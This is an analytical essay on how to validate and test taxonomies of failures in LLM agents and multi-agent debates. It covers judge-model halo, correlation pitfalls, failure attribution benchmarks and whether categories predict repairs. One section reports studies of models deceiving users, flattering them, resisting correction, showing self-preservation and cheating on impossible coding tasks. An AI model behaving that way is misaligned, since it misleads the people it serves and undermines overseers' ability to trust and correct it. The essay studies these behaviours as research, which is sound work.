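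Their reason was that every score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait. In a 1934 study they re-examined, students rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The students' ratings of honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only 0.12 with the test's measure of honesty. The students may have rated their friends highly on everything, but someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that honest students are also polite.

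Campbell and Fiske set four requirements, which carry over to failure categories as follows:

- Measures of the same category by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
- They should correlate more strongly than measures of different categories by different methods.
- They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different categories by the same method.
- The categories should relate to one another in the same pattern under every method.

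A measure can fail by correlating too strongly with something it was supposed to differ from. This happened to a test of "social intelligence" in the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental ability.

### An example with people and a judge model

Suppose human coders and a judge model separately decide whether each of four categories applies to each of 400 failures, and each category applies to about a fifth of the failures. The table gives invented correlations for two pairs of categories.

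| Labels compared | "Repeats a finished step" and "skips a check" | "Goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" |
|---|---|---|
| Same category, people and judge | 0.62 and 0.55 | 0.50 and 0.46 |
| Different categories, both labelled by people | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Different categories, both labelled by the judge | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Different categories, one labelled by people and one by the judge | 0.08 and 0.10 | 0.45 and 0.48 |

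"Repeats a finished step" and "skips a check" pass the test for distinctness. They are more closely associated in the judge's labels than in people's, but the judge's figure of 0.28 is still well below the 0.55 and 0.62 for the same category across methods.

"Goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" are not distinct. The judge's labels for the two correlate at 0.74, far more than its labels for either category correlate with people's. This could be a quirk of the judge, but people's labels for the two also correlate at 0.58. People's "instruction non-compliance" labels even match the judge's "goal deviation" labels slightly better (0.48) than its "instruction non-compliance" labels (0.46).

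Teams that already check a judge against people, category by category, have all the data for this table. They only have to calculate the correlations between categories as well.

Small gaps between correlations can arise by chance. With 400 failures and yes/no labels that apply to a fifth of them, a correlation near 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the original guidelines had no significance tests and used raw correlations, which measurement error distorts. If coders are careless about one category, its correlation across methods will drop even if it overlaps with no other category. Marsh and colleagues correct the correlations for error and test the differences statistically, but this requires several separate indicators of each category.

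The two methods also have to be very different. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one scale, with reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. If a person and a judge model read the same trace with the same codebook, their agreement is closer to the reliability end. A program that searches the logs for repeated calls would be a more independent check on "repeats a finished step".

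### One judge is one method

A taxonomy can't pass this test using labels from a single judge model, because they only show how strongly different categories correlate within one method, not across methods. If two categories correlate strongly, the failures may really occur together, or the judge may form a general impression of a run and mark every category to match. Psychologists call the second possibility a halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, using evidence such as a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. Running the same judge again doesn't show which explanation is right, since a halo effect would probably influence both sets of labels.

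The evidence on halo in judge models is mixed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how far twelve judges' scores for different traits of an essay still rose and fell together after the researchers fitted a statistical model to them. The average was 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. Whether human raters showed less halo depends on the calculation, because the same people had values of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed together with the judges.

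*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two judge models separated four criteria for summaries about as sharply as experts did, and much more sharply than crowd workers. But the judges and the experts differed in which criteria they scored similarly. This is a problem under Campbell and Fiske's fourth requirement, and you can't detect it from the judges' scores alone.

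Asking about one category at a time should reduce halo, which is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so in its main runs. Adding a second judge model also helps, but less than adding a person would, because models can react to the same superficial features. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that programs using only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main standard for a similar reason, although people rated only 300 of the 2,500 responses.

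*A Judge Should Know What Changed* also suggests a more direct check. A valid judge should change its verdict when a small edit alters the relevant property, and keep it when an edit doesn't. To apply this to failure categories, a researcher could take a trace with a repeated step and a skipped check, and insert the missing check. The judge should then drop the label "skips a check" and keep "repeats a finished step". If it drops both, it isn't separating the two categories.

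### Why a low correlation proves little

Low correlations between categories don't prove that the categories are distinct, although makers of taxonomies sometimes offer them as evidence. Correlations can also be low for other reasons, such as the statistical effect of some failures being rare.

The correlation between two yes/no labels is called the phi coefficient. If A and B are two failure modes, and P is the share of runs in which something occurs, then

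phi = [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B))]

Phi can reach 1 only if A and B are equally common. Otherwise, it is highest when the rarer mode, A, never occurs without B. P(A and B) then equals P(A), and the formula simplifies to

maximum phi = √[P(A)(1 − P(B)) / (P(B)(1 − P(A)))]

Suppose failure mode A occurs in 3% of runs and B in 16%. Their correlation can be at most √[(0.03 × 0.84) / (0.16 × 0.97)] = √0.162, or about 0.40, which it reaches when every run with A also has B. A reader who sees 0.40 in a table of correlations might call the two modes only moderately related.

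The next table shows what phi would be for different amounts of overlap in 1,000 runs, of which 30 have A and 160 have B.

| Runs with both | Phi | Share of A runs that have B | Share of B runs that have A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.40 | 100% | 19% |
| 15 | 0.16 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 17% | 3% |
| 0 | −0.08 | 0% | 0% |

Half the runs with A also have B, about three times B's overall rate, even though phi is only 0.16. The conditional rates in the last two columns show this overlap and also its direction, which phi can't show. If A always comes with B but B usually occurs without A, A may be a special case of B or one of its causes.

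Unreliable labels also lower correlations. Two labels for the same failure would correlate at only about 0.31, by Spearman's formula, if each had a reliability of 0.31.

Requiring coders to choose one label per failure can make two names for the same problem negatively correlated. For example, if the problem accounts for a fifth of failures and coders split evenly between the names, each name applies to 10% of failures and the two never occur together. Their correlation, phi, is then (0 − 0.01) / 0.09 = −0.11. A confusion table, which compares two coders' labels for the same failures, is better evidence here because it would show the coders choosing different names for the same failure about half the time.

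Researchers who report correlations should also publish a confusion table, to show which categories coders mistake for each other, and conditional rates, to show which categories the same coder finds together.

### Does a failure have one cause?

Some overlap may come from the failures themselves. In the airflow run, the malformed call, the repeated attempts and the invented figures were different mistakes, and it isn't obvious that any one of them caused the failure. Researchers who build benchmarks for "failure attribution", the task of finding which agent and which step caused a failure, have to decide whether a run like this has a single cause.

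Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, attribute each failure to one responsible agent and one decisive step. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled in this way. An error is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later actions to be correct, would have turned failure into success. When a run contains several decisive errors, they choose the earliest.

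This rule is not entirely clear. If correcting a mistake also makes all the later actions correct, the first mistake in a run will almost always count as decisive, even if it was trivial. In practice, the annotators tried to pick the most severe mistakes, a judgment that Zhang and colleagues concede can be subjective. The three annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those cases by discussion.

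*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also assigns each failure to one agent and one step, but it chooses the step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, Who&When would attribute the failure to the agent that invented the fact. Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the checker, because the run was recoverable until then. Either answer could lead to a sensible repair, but the two rules would produce different charts of which agents fail most often.

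The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs. Before any discussion, the annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the decisive step. By Krippendorff's standard, 0.72 is high enough to support tentative conclusions, but 0.64 is slightly too low.

Some disagreement about causes comes from a lack of evidence. Who&When records what agents wrote but not what they received, and Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from those logs. Their automated method found the step that caused the failure in 30% of TraceElephant runs with full traces, but in only 17% without the inputs and system description.

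*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a failure has a single cause. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to failure, giving a reason and a better action for each. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by exactly two, and 56.1% by only one. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

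In and colleagues treat these differences as information. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks writing code first was acceptable, so they blame different steps. The benchmark keeps both answers and ranks steps by how many experts marked them, so a developer can see which steps to investigate first.

That is a sensible use of disagreement, but it probably overstates how much of the disagreement reflects different points of view. The runs of the hand-built system averaged 33 steps, and an expert who missed a bad step left the same blank as one who considered it harmless. The experts also had no common rule for borderline steps. Showing each expert the steps that only the others had marked, with their reasons, could separate these explanations. The expert might say they had missed the step, but if they still think it was fine, the disagreement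 is real.

### One label or several

There are good practical reasons to give each failure only one label. An engineer can usually test only one change at a time and needs to know where to begin. Single labels also make the categories' shares add up to 100%, and they prevent an early mistake from being counted again for its consequences.

But allowing only one label per case discards information, and the choice of what to discard can determine the result, as it did when Beesetty changed the order of checks for solutions that showed several failure modes. It also makes distinctness almost impossible to test. Categories that can't occur together will correlate negatively whether they are separate problems or two names for the same problem, so coders have to be allowed to apply both labels to the same case to find out which is true.

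The best compromise is to record every label that applies and mark one as primary under a published rule, as *Repair or Resample?* did. Recording which failure led to which would be better still. For the airflow run, a coder could note that the malformed call led to the repeated attempts, and that the failed search left the first agent without the figures it then invented. Other researchers could then count causes or symptoms from the same data without rereading the traces.

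### Do separate misbehaviours vary together?

The same question arises for whole models. If models that deceive users also tend to flatter them and resist correction, these may be different names for one tendency. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this and got quite different results.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, using 904 scenarios. Scores on the behaviours correlated at 0.54 on average. In a principal component analysis, which looks for the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models, one component accounted for 60.2% of the variation. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that didn't load positively on it. They conclude that alignment behaves like a single construct, comparable to general intelligence.

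However, one judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced all the scores. Petrova and Burden compared its scores with people's on 50 scenarios, and the overall scores correlated at 0.84. But agreement on which of the listed problems were present was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect. A halo effect would produce this pattern of similar verdicts for different reasons, but unclear criteria could too. General capability could also explain the common component. The two correlated at 0.72 across the 19 models with a capability score, so capability could account for about half the component's variation.

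*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports a much weaker pattern across 13 of the company's models, using a varied collection of public and internal evaluations. The average correlation between evaluations was 0.107, and the first component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. The greater variety of methods may explain part of the drop from 0.54 to 0.107, but the 13 models also came from one company and may have differed less to begin with.

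Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained two models identically except that, for 5% of the training, one received health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and for avoiding deception in its reasoning from 0.595 to 0.663. This is better evidence of a connection than a correlation between existing models, because the researchers changed one thing and saw others change. It still doesn't show that cheating and deception are one failure, because a single intervention can reduce two distinct failures, just as one drug can relieve both fever and pain.

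In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured how much each of eight misbehaviours increased in the 104 resulting models. Two judge models scored the answers, using a separate rubric for each misbehaviour.

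The eight behaviours mostly rose together. One component accounted for 77.5% of the variation. The effective number of dimensions was 1.63, where 1 would mean the behaviours were perfectly correlated and 8 would mean they were independent. Deception and CBRN risk (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) accounted for most of the remaining variation.

This is weaker evidence for a single tendency than it seems, because Domingues and colleagues removed the average differences between datasets before the analysis, which left mainly differences between the eight models. Some models changed a great deal whatever the training, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the training method reached only part of its network. Much of the common component may therefore measure how strongly the training affected each model. Deception and CBRN risk appear to be separate,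 but this is also uncertain because the checks on the judges found the lowest agreement for those two behaviours.

Behaviours can share a strong common tendency and still need separate measurements. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of trained models that had identical overall rates of misaligned answers to eight standard questions. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible rate. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the standard questions even though discrimination had risen by 0.18.

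Studies of models' internal activity give mixed evidence on whether failure categories are distinct. Some researchers attribute emergent misalignment to a "persona", a pattern of internal activity that training strengthens and that affects many behaviours at once, but Domingues and colleagues describe this explanation as contested. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separable internal representations for behaviours usually labelled sycophancy. Researchers could change how much a model praised users without changing how readily it gave in to their mistaken opinions. Reducing one kind of sycophancy therefore may not reduce the other.

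### When to merge, split or rank

Two categories should be merged if people and judges keep confusing them, if labels for one correlate as strongly with labels for the other as with labels for the same category from a different method, and if nobody can describe a failure that clearly belongs to only one. "Goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" would be good candidates if real data looked like the invented table. A rise in kappa isn't enough to justify a merge, because merging categories that coders confuse usually raises kappa even when the distinction was worth keeping.

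Frequent co-occurrence alone is a poor reason to merge two categories. Malformed calls and repeated calls can occur together, as in the airflow run, and still be different mistakes. If one category occurs almost only in runs that have another, the codebook should list it as a subcategory of the other or as a possible cause, depending on what the traces show.

A category should be split when its parts can change independently, as praise and deference did. Agreement between coders should then be measured for the new categories, because coders may not be able to see the difference that an experiment found inside the model.

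Ranking is useful when several causes are plausible and someone has to decide which to investigate first. The ranking should come with the full set of labels and the rule used to produce it, such as ordering steps by how many experts marked them. Otherwise a developer can't tell whether all three experts chose the top cause or only one did.

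## Do the categories predict anything?

A developer who starts with the top-ranked cause of failure is predicting that fixing it will help. Most uses of a failure taxonomy depend on a prediction like this, and researchers can test it. A category might support four main predictions, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

| Prediction | Cases needed from outside the corpus | Baseline that ignores the taxonomy |
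|---|---|---|
| Whether the task fails | Successful runs, coded without knowledge of the outcome | Difficulty of the task, length of the run |
| Whether the failure recurs | Later runs of the same system | How often that failure occurs overall |
| Which fix works | Fresh failures on which someone tries several fixes | The fix that works best on average |
| What a new system will do | Runs of a system that played no part in building the categories | The average record of earlier systems |

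Testing the categories requires cases from outside the corpus, because the people who built the categories had already read the cases in it. If they noticed that a retry limit would have saved three runs, they may have defined a category to fit those three. The test also needs a baseline, which is how often the same fix works across all failures. If a retry limit fixes 60% of the failures labelled "repeats a finished step" and 60% of all failures, the label doesn't help predict whether the limit will work.

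### Errors in debates that ended well

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which three to seven agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers, and revise their own for up to five rounds. The questions covered finance, medicine, ethics, coding and other subjects. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the corpus was the 3,211 of those that lasted more than one round.

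The researchers set six broad categories in advance as reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools or evidence. A language model summarised each failed debate and proposed tags for what went wrong. Tags that fitted no existing category became candidates for new ones. The finished taxonomy divides the six broad categories into 24 narrower ones, some of which are subdivided further.

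To test coverage, three annotators read each of 200 failed debates and described the errors in their own words before seeing the taxonomy. Of these errors, 93.4% fitted a narrower category and 98.1% fitted a broad one. This is a better test than most, because the annotators couldn't tailor their descriptions to the categories. But the 200 debates came from the same pool of failures as the taxonomy, so the test provides little evidence about failures in other systems.

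The annotators then applied the taxonomy themselves. Their labels had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.73 for the narrower categories and 0.82 for the broad ones. Chance inflates both figures. The automatic labels put a recovery failure in 94.9% of failed debates and a consensus failure in 83.4%, so two people who assigned both labels to every debate would usually overlap.

Many makers of taxonomies examine only failures. Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that lasted more than one round and reached the right answer. Without knowing how each debate ended, a model listed any errors it could support with a quotation. It found at least one error in 91.2% of the debates, and 2.4 errors on average. So finding an error in a failed run is weak evidence that the error caused the failure.

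| Type of error | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Tool or evidence use | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Consensus | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Recovery | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Coordination | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Premature consensus (a type of consensus error) | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Persistent wrong framing (a type of recovery error) | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Knowing that a debate contains a reasoning error doesn't help at all to predict whether it fails. About a third of the failed debates contain one, so anyone who had looked only at the failures might have set out to reduce reasoning errors. The category may be too broad, grouping mistakes that make a debate fail with harmless ones.

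Persistent wrong framing means that agents keep a mistaken interpretation after someone has offered a correction or an alternative. It was 7.5 times as common in failure as in success. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them.

The failed debates were weighted so that both groups had the same mix of datasets, but the questions were not matched for difficulty. A hard question could produce both a stubborn misreading and a wrong answer. Even the length of a debate is a fair predictor of whether its answer is right. Debates that ended after one round reached the right answer 82.1% of the time, and longer ones 46.4% of the time. Limiting the comparison to longer debates removes some of this effect, but a five-round debate probably still involves a harder question than a two-round one.

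### Is "failed recovery" just another name for failure?

Pitre and colleagues also used different prompts to code the successful and failed debates. The prompt for failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, and a coder who knows that the answer was wrong will look for the moment when the agents should have corrected it. The difference in prompts seems to have affected the results. Communication errors turned up in 34.6% of successes and only 18.4% of failures, which Pitre and colleagues attribute mainly to minor problems that only the blind prompt, used for successes, picked up. They therefore interpret only large gaps, which is sensible, but the largest gaps are in the categories where knowing the answer would help a coder most.

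A bigger problem is that the definitions include part of what the categories seem to predict. "Failed recovery after disagreement" applies when agents notice a disagreement but don't resolve it successfully or "turn it into a correct final answer", so a debate that ended with the correct answer can hardly qualify. The definition of "persistent wrong framing" doesn't mention the answer, but a group that keeps a mistaken interpretation to the end will seldom answer correctly. The definition of schizophrenia that requires some chronicity has the same problem.

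Another part of the same study gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Pitre and colleagues wanted to predict errors during a debate, so they needed labels that didn't depend on the outcome. They redefined failed recovery as a visible disagreement in which the group stays split or one side gives in to a majority, confidence or authority rather than to the merits of the argument. A model that didn't know the outcomes then labeled 152 pairs of debates. The two debates in each pair were on the same question, but one reached the right answer and the other a wrong one.

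The model found premature consensus in 134 of 304 debates, failed recovery in 136 of 303, and failure to recover after an agent abstained in 92 of 299. About half of the debates with each label reached the wrong answer. If premature consensus had still been 3.5 times as common in debates that reached the wrong answer as in those that reached the right one, about 78% of the debates with that label would have been wrong.

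The association with failure almost disappeared. Several things had changed at once, including the prompt, the definitions, the matching of questions and the model that did the coding, so we can't tell which was responsible. If it was the matching, premature consensus could still be a useful sign that a question is hard, but it wouldn't help anyone tell which of two debates on the same question had gone wrong.

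Recoding the original failed debates with the blind prompt used for the successes would be an easy way to find out more. The whole project cost an estimated $38 to $50 in model fees.

### Warnings one round ahead

Pitre and colleagues used the 304 debates to train a system that predicts, after each round, whether a particular error will begin in the next one. The system is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs are 40 measurements of the agents' answers and stated confidence, such as how many agents have just changed their answers, and don't include the text the agents wrote. The researchers tested the system on unseen questions by holding out one pair of debates at a time and training on the rest.

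The table reports AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher risk score to a random round just before an error than to a random round with no error coming. Guessing gives 0.5. The simple model uses only the round number, whether the agents disagree, and how many different answers they have given.

| Error to predict | Random forest | Simple model | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
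| Failed recovery after disagreement | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| No recovery after an abstention | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

For the first two errors, most of the predictive power comes from three numbers that anyone could read off the debate. The result for abstentions looks much better, but a simple rule does about as well. Warning whenever an agent has just abstained catches 92% of the affected debates, and 74% of its warnings are correct. The random forest catches 74%, and 88% of its warnings are correct. An abstention is also the first half of this category's definition, so we should expect it to help predict the category.

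The study also reports "accuracy" with and without the system: 66% against 56% for premature consensus, 58% against 55% for failed recovery, and 89% against 69% for abstentions. Accuracy here means the share of debates classified correctly, not the share of questions the agents answered correctly. The figures without the system are what you would get by never giving a warning.

The forest's success is some evidence that the labels follow a pattern, since nobody could predict random labels. When the researchers coded premature consensus twice, the two runs agreed with a kappa of 0.62. But a user needs to know what follows from a category, and the forest predicts only the category itself. These errors were about as common in debates that reached the right answer as in those that didn't, so preventing them might not produce more right answers. Pitre and colleagues suggest a different response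 to each warning, such as checking the evidence before the group agrees. Trying those responses in a randomly chosen half of the debates would show whether the warnings are useful.

### Will the same failure come back?

Some errors make others more likely later in the same debate. After premature consensus, agents went on to ignore a tool's result in 11.6% of debates, 2.79 times the rate after the same round in comparable debates without premature consensus. They went on to ignore a correction in 16.5%, 1.62 times the comparable rate. Premature consensus and persistent wrong framing often appear in the same debate, but seeing one hardly changes the chance that the other will follow, so their co-occurrence is no use for forecasting.

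Predicting recurrence across tasks is harder, because someone has to decide what counts as the same failure. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes one agent that analyses data but doesn't export the CSV file it was asked for, and another that queries a database but doesn't export the JSON file. A category such as "CSV error" would include only the first, although both agents complete the computation without delivering the output. *ProbeAgent* uses explanations like this to write new tests that a program can check. If the explanation is right, an agent that failed this way should fail new tests that require it to deliver a file more often than equally hard tests that don't.

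### Categories chosen to point to a repair

In 1992, Ram Chillarege and colleagues at IBM published Orthogonal Defect Classification, which sorts software defects by how they are repaired. The programmer who fixes a defect records what kind of change the fix required. An "assignment" fix, such as giving a variable the right starting value, points to a slip in coding, while a "function" fix requires a change to the design and so points to the design stage.

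Chillarege and colleagues chose the defect types so that each type's share of the total should change in a known way as a product moves through development. Design defects, for example, should make up a smaller share in late testing. If they don't, managers have a reason to review the design before paying for more tests. This makes the scheme easy to prove wrong, because a type that appeared equally often at every stage wouldn't help managers decide where to look.

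Later researchers tested whether different people would choose the same type for a defect. In 1998 Khaled El Emam and Isabella Wieczorek found that classifications of defects from code inspections were generally repeatable, although people confused some types more than others. In 2004 Kennet Henningsson and Claes Wohlin asked eight people to classify 30 faults independently under a similar scheme, and agreement was poor. Someone who labels an agent's trace usually has to guess what the repair would involve, which a programmer who has just fixed a defect already knows.

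### Does the failure's category show which repair will work?

In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in nearly 719,000 agent runs. They ran four models on nine benchmarks and varied the written instructions (called skills), the spending limit, and the harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools. A richer harness might report an error to the model and let it try again.

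Before looking at which repairs had worked, the researchers labelled the failures and chose a repair for each label. Failures of knowledge or reasoning called for a stronger model, failures of execution or answer format called for a richer harness, and failures to follow a procedure called for a skill. The researchers then compared the matched repair's results with the average result of the other repairs.

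| Kind of failure | Matched repair | Advantage over the other repairs, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or reasoning | Stronger model | 64.5 (58.7 to 70.2) |
| Execution | Richer harness | 9.6 (4.8 to 13.9) |
| Procedure | Skill | 3.8 (−5.7 to 14.5) |

The 64.5 points are weaker evidence for the categories than they appear, because a stronger model rescued the most failures of every kind, and choosing a stronger model doesn't require a taxonomy. The harness result is better evidence. Among repairs that kept the same model, a richer harness rescued 33.5% of execution failures, compared with 18.4% for the next best repair. The evidence doesn't show that the label helps for procedural failures.

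Jin and colleagues also used a program to predict what kind of failure each new task would cause and choose a configuration to suit. It succeeded on 40.1% of tasks, but using one fixed configuration for every task succeeded on 45.3%. Better choices were possible, since a selector that had seen the results of one repeat of the experiment scored 49.2% on the other repeats. The kind of failure is informative once it has happened, but it seems hard to predict well enough to beat a good fixed configuration.

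Only 56.5% of the failures had a label, and Jin and colleagues left a mathematics benchmark out of this analysis because a second judge couldn't reproduce its labels.

On some tasks, a much cruder distinction predicted very well which failures a model could fix. Jin and colleagues divided one small model's failures by whether the trace contained a visible error, then checked which ones the model could fix when the harness reported errors back to it. On a reading test, it fixed 76.9% of the failures with a visible error and 1.3% of the rest. On spreadsheet tasks the figures were much closer, at 21.5% and 17.4%. These two categories, which a program can assign from the logs, are a demanding baseline for any longer list.

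*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) similarly found that the effect of rewording a tool's error messages depends on the type of failure. When the agent had made the mistake itself, such as leaving out a field, no wording changed its recovery rate by more than four percentage points compared with a generic notice. When the agent lacked permission and was told only the cause, it gave up at least 89% of the time. It recovered in 28% of trials when the message said "Please re-authorize to continue", and in 53% when the message named the login tool. An engineer who knew the failure type would therefore know where better messages were worth writing.

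The strictest prediction is that a repair for one failure will also help fix the others in its category. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small model was shown one question it had failed, with the correct answer, and asked to revise its general instructions. The revision fixed that question 51.9% of the time and the model's other failures 27.4% of the time. But it fixed other failures in the same category only 3.6 percentage points more often than failures in different categories, a difference that could easily be chance.

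He then planted faulty rules in the instructions, such as one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, so that many failures in a category had the same cause. This time, the other failures in the category did 21.1 points better than failures elsewhere (95% interval 5.9 to 36.4). The categories were types of question, such as arithmetic and counting, so the experiment didn't test failure modes. But it suggests an easy way to test them, by repairing a single failure and checking whether the rest of its category improves more than other failures do.

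### Do repair systems need their categories?

Several systems classify an agent's errors and use the classification to correct the agent. *AgentDebug* has categories for memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system. It looks for the root error in a failed run and gives the agent feedback, which raised success across household, research and shopping tasks by 26% in relative terms (a 50% success rate would become 63%). But the feedback may help because it points to the right step or contains good advice, whatever the category is called, so the gain doesn't show whether the categories themselves helped.

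*Doctor-RAG* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the categories. It repairs agents that search documents before they answer, using a different repair for each type of error. Replacing these with one generic repair shrank the improvement in exact-match accuracy by 7 to 11 points, partly because the agent would search again when only the format of its answer was wrong. This is good evidence for having several repairs, but the generic repair may also have been worse in itself, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with sorting errors by type.

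The effect was smaller in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026), which turns a taxonomy of a model's errors into advice for its prompt. Writing the advice from ten raw failed traces instead of the taxonomy lowered the score on a logical reasoning test by about two percentage points. Ten traces may also contain less information than a taxonomy built from many, so even this difference may not come from the categories.

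A cleaner control keeps the categories and the advice but shuffles the labels between them. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this control and also compares taxonomies of different sizes. Its method uses the mistakes of small models to help a large one from the same family. Small models attempt about 15,000 maths problems, and another model labels the failure modes in each wrong solution and writes a critique. With each new problem, the large model then receives a few of these wrong solutions and their critiques, chosen to cover the most common mistakes in its family.

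| What the large model receives | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark (%) | Average of four benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary worked examples | 80.5 | 56.8 |
| Critiques with shuffled labels | 81.6 | 57.8 |
| Critiques chosen with 8 categories | 82.7 | 58.7 |
| Critiques chosen with 20 categories | 84.0 | 59.9 |
| Critiques chosen with 45 categories | 83.3 | 59.3 |

With 20 categories, accuracy on MATH rose by 3.5 percentage points. Critiques with shuffled labels still raised it by 1.1 points, so the other 2.4 depended on matching the critique to the failure mode. No other repair system has as direct an estimate of what its labels contribute.

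Comparing taxonomies of different sizes is also the right kind of test, because it measures how well the categories serve their purpose. Wu and colleagues suggest that 8 categories lose useful detail and that 45 leave too few examples in each. That is plausible, but the differences are small. The gap between 20 and 45 categories on MATH is 0.7 points, or 35 problems out of 5,000, and the 95% interval for the 20-category result alone extends 0.9 points either way. The four-benchmark average is a poor guide because it includes AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. A single run's score there can only change in steps of 3.3 points, so it's unclear how Wu and colleagues got 24.6%.

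The labelling model agreed with people at a kappa of 0.74 on 100 solutions, and people agreed with one another at 0.80. Two other models agreed with the labelling model at 0.77 and 0.73 on 300 solutions. Wu and colleagues don't give separate figures for the sets of 8 and 45 categories. Merging categories usually raises agreement, so a team that chose its taxonomy by kappa might well have chosen the set of 8, which was the least useful of the three.

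### What will a new system do?

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) objects that existing taxonomies don't help readers predict a system's failures from its design. MAST lists fourteen ways a multi-agent system can fail, but readers can't use it to work out which of them a particular design is likely to produce. MAST's developers have compared successful and failed runs and tried some repairs, but neither the comparisons nor the repairs answer this objection.

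Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote down their predictions before testing them. They arranged copies of one model in five ways: answering separately and averaging their answers, criticising one another, working as specialists under a planner, working in sequence, and talking until they agreed. Each arrangement forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction-market questions, all settled after the model's training data ended.

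They scored forecasts by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. It can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is high if, say, events that a system calls 80% likely happen only half the time. Resolution is high if the system gives clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. The agents that talked until they agreed had the worst score of the five, 0.249 (uncertainty) + 0.026 (calibration error) − 0.094 (resolution) = 0.181. They also had the lowest resolution, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted, because agreement removes useful differences of opinion.

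The paper counts three of its five predictions as upheld, but its detailed results fully support only two. Two others are partly upheld, and one is contradicted, since the planner was supposed to improve calibration and didn't. One of the partly upheld predictions, that a sequence of agents would depend critically on its first stage, would fit almost any score. No difference between two arrangements was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.075. The paper estimates that about 500 questions would settle the comparisons with the agents that talked until they agreed.

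The study also measures forecast errors rather than failure modes. Nobody coded the traces to see whether skipped checks or ignored corrections were more common in one arrangement than another. But Nechepurenko and Shuvalov published the traces, so other researchers could code them with MAST's categories and test whether design predicts any of them.

Pitre and colleagues compared pairs of systems that differed in one design feature and answered the same questions. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Consensus errors became a larger share of the remaining failures but occurred less often, so a forecast for a new system should give failures per run, not shares of failures. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly change the failure rate, but the larger groups more often overrode a minority that had the right answer.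 The rates of premature consensus and persistent wrong framing didn't change detectably with the number of agents, their roles, a supervisor or the choice of model. After such a change, a system's old rates of these two failures may be the best available forecast.

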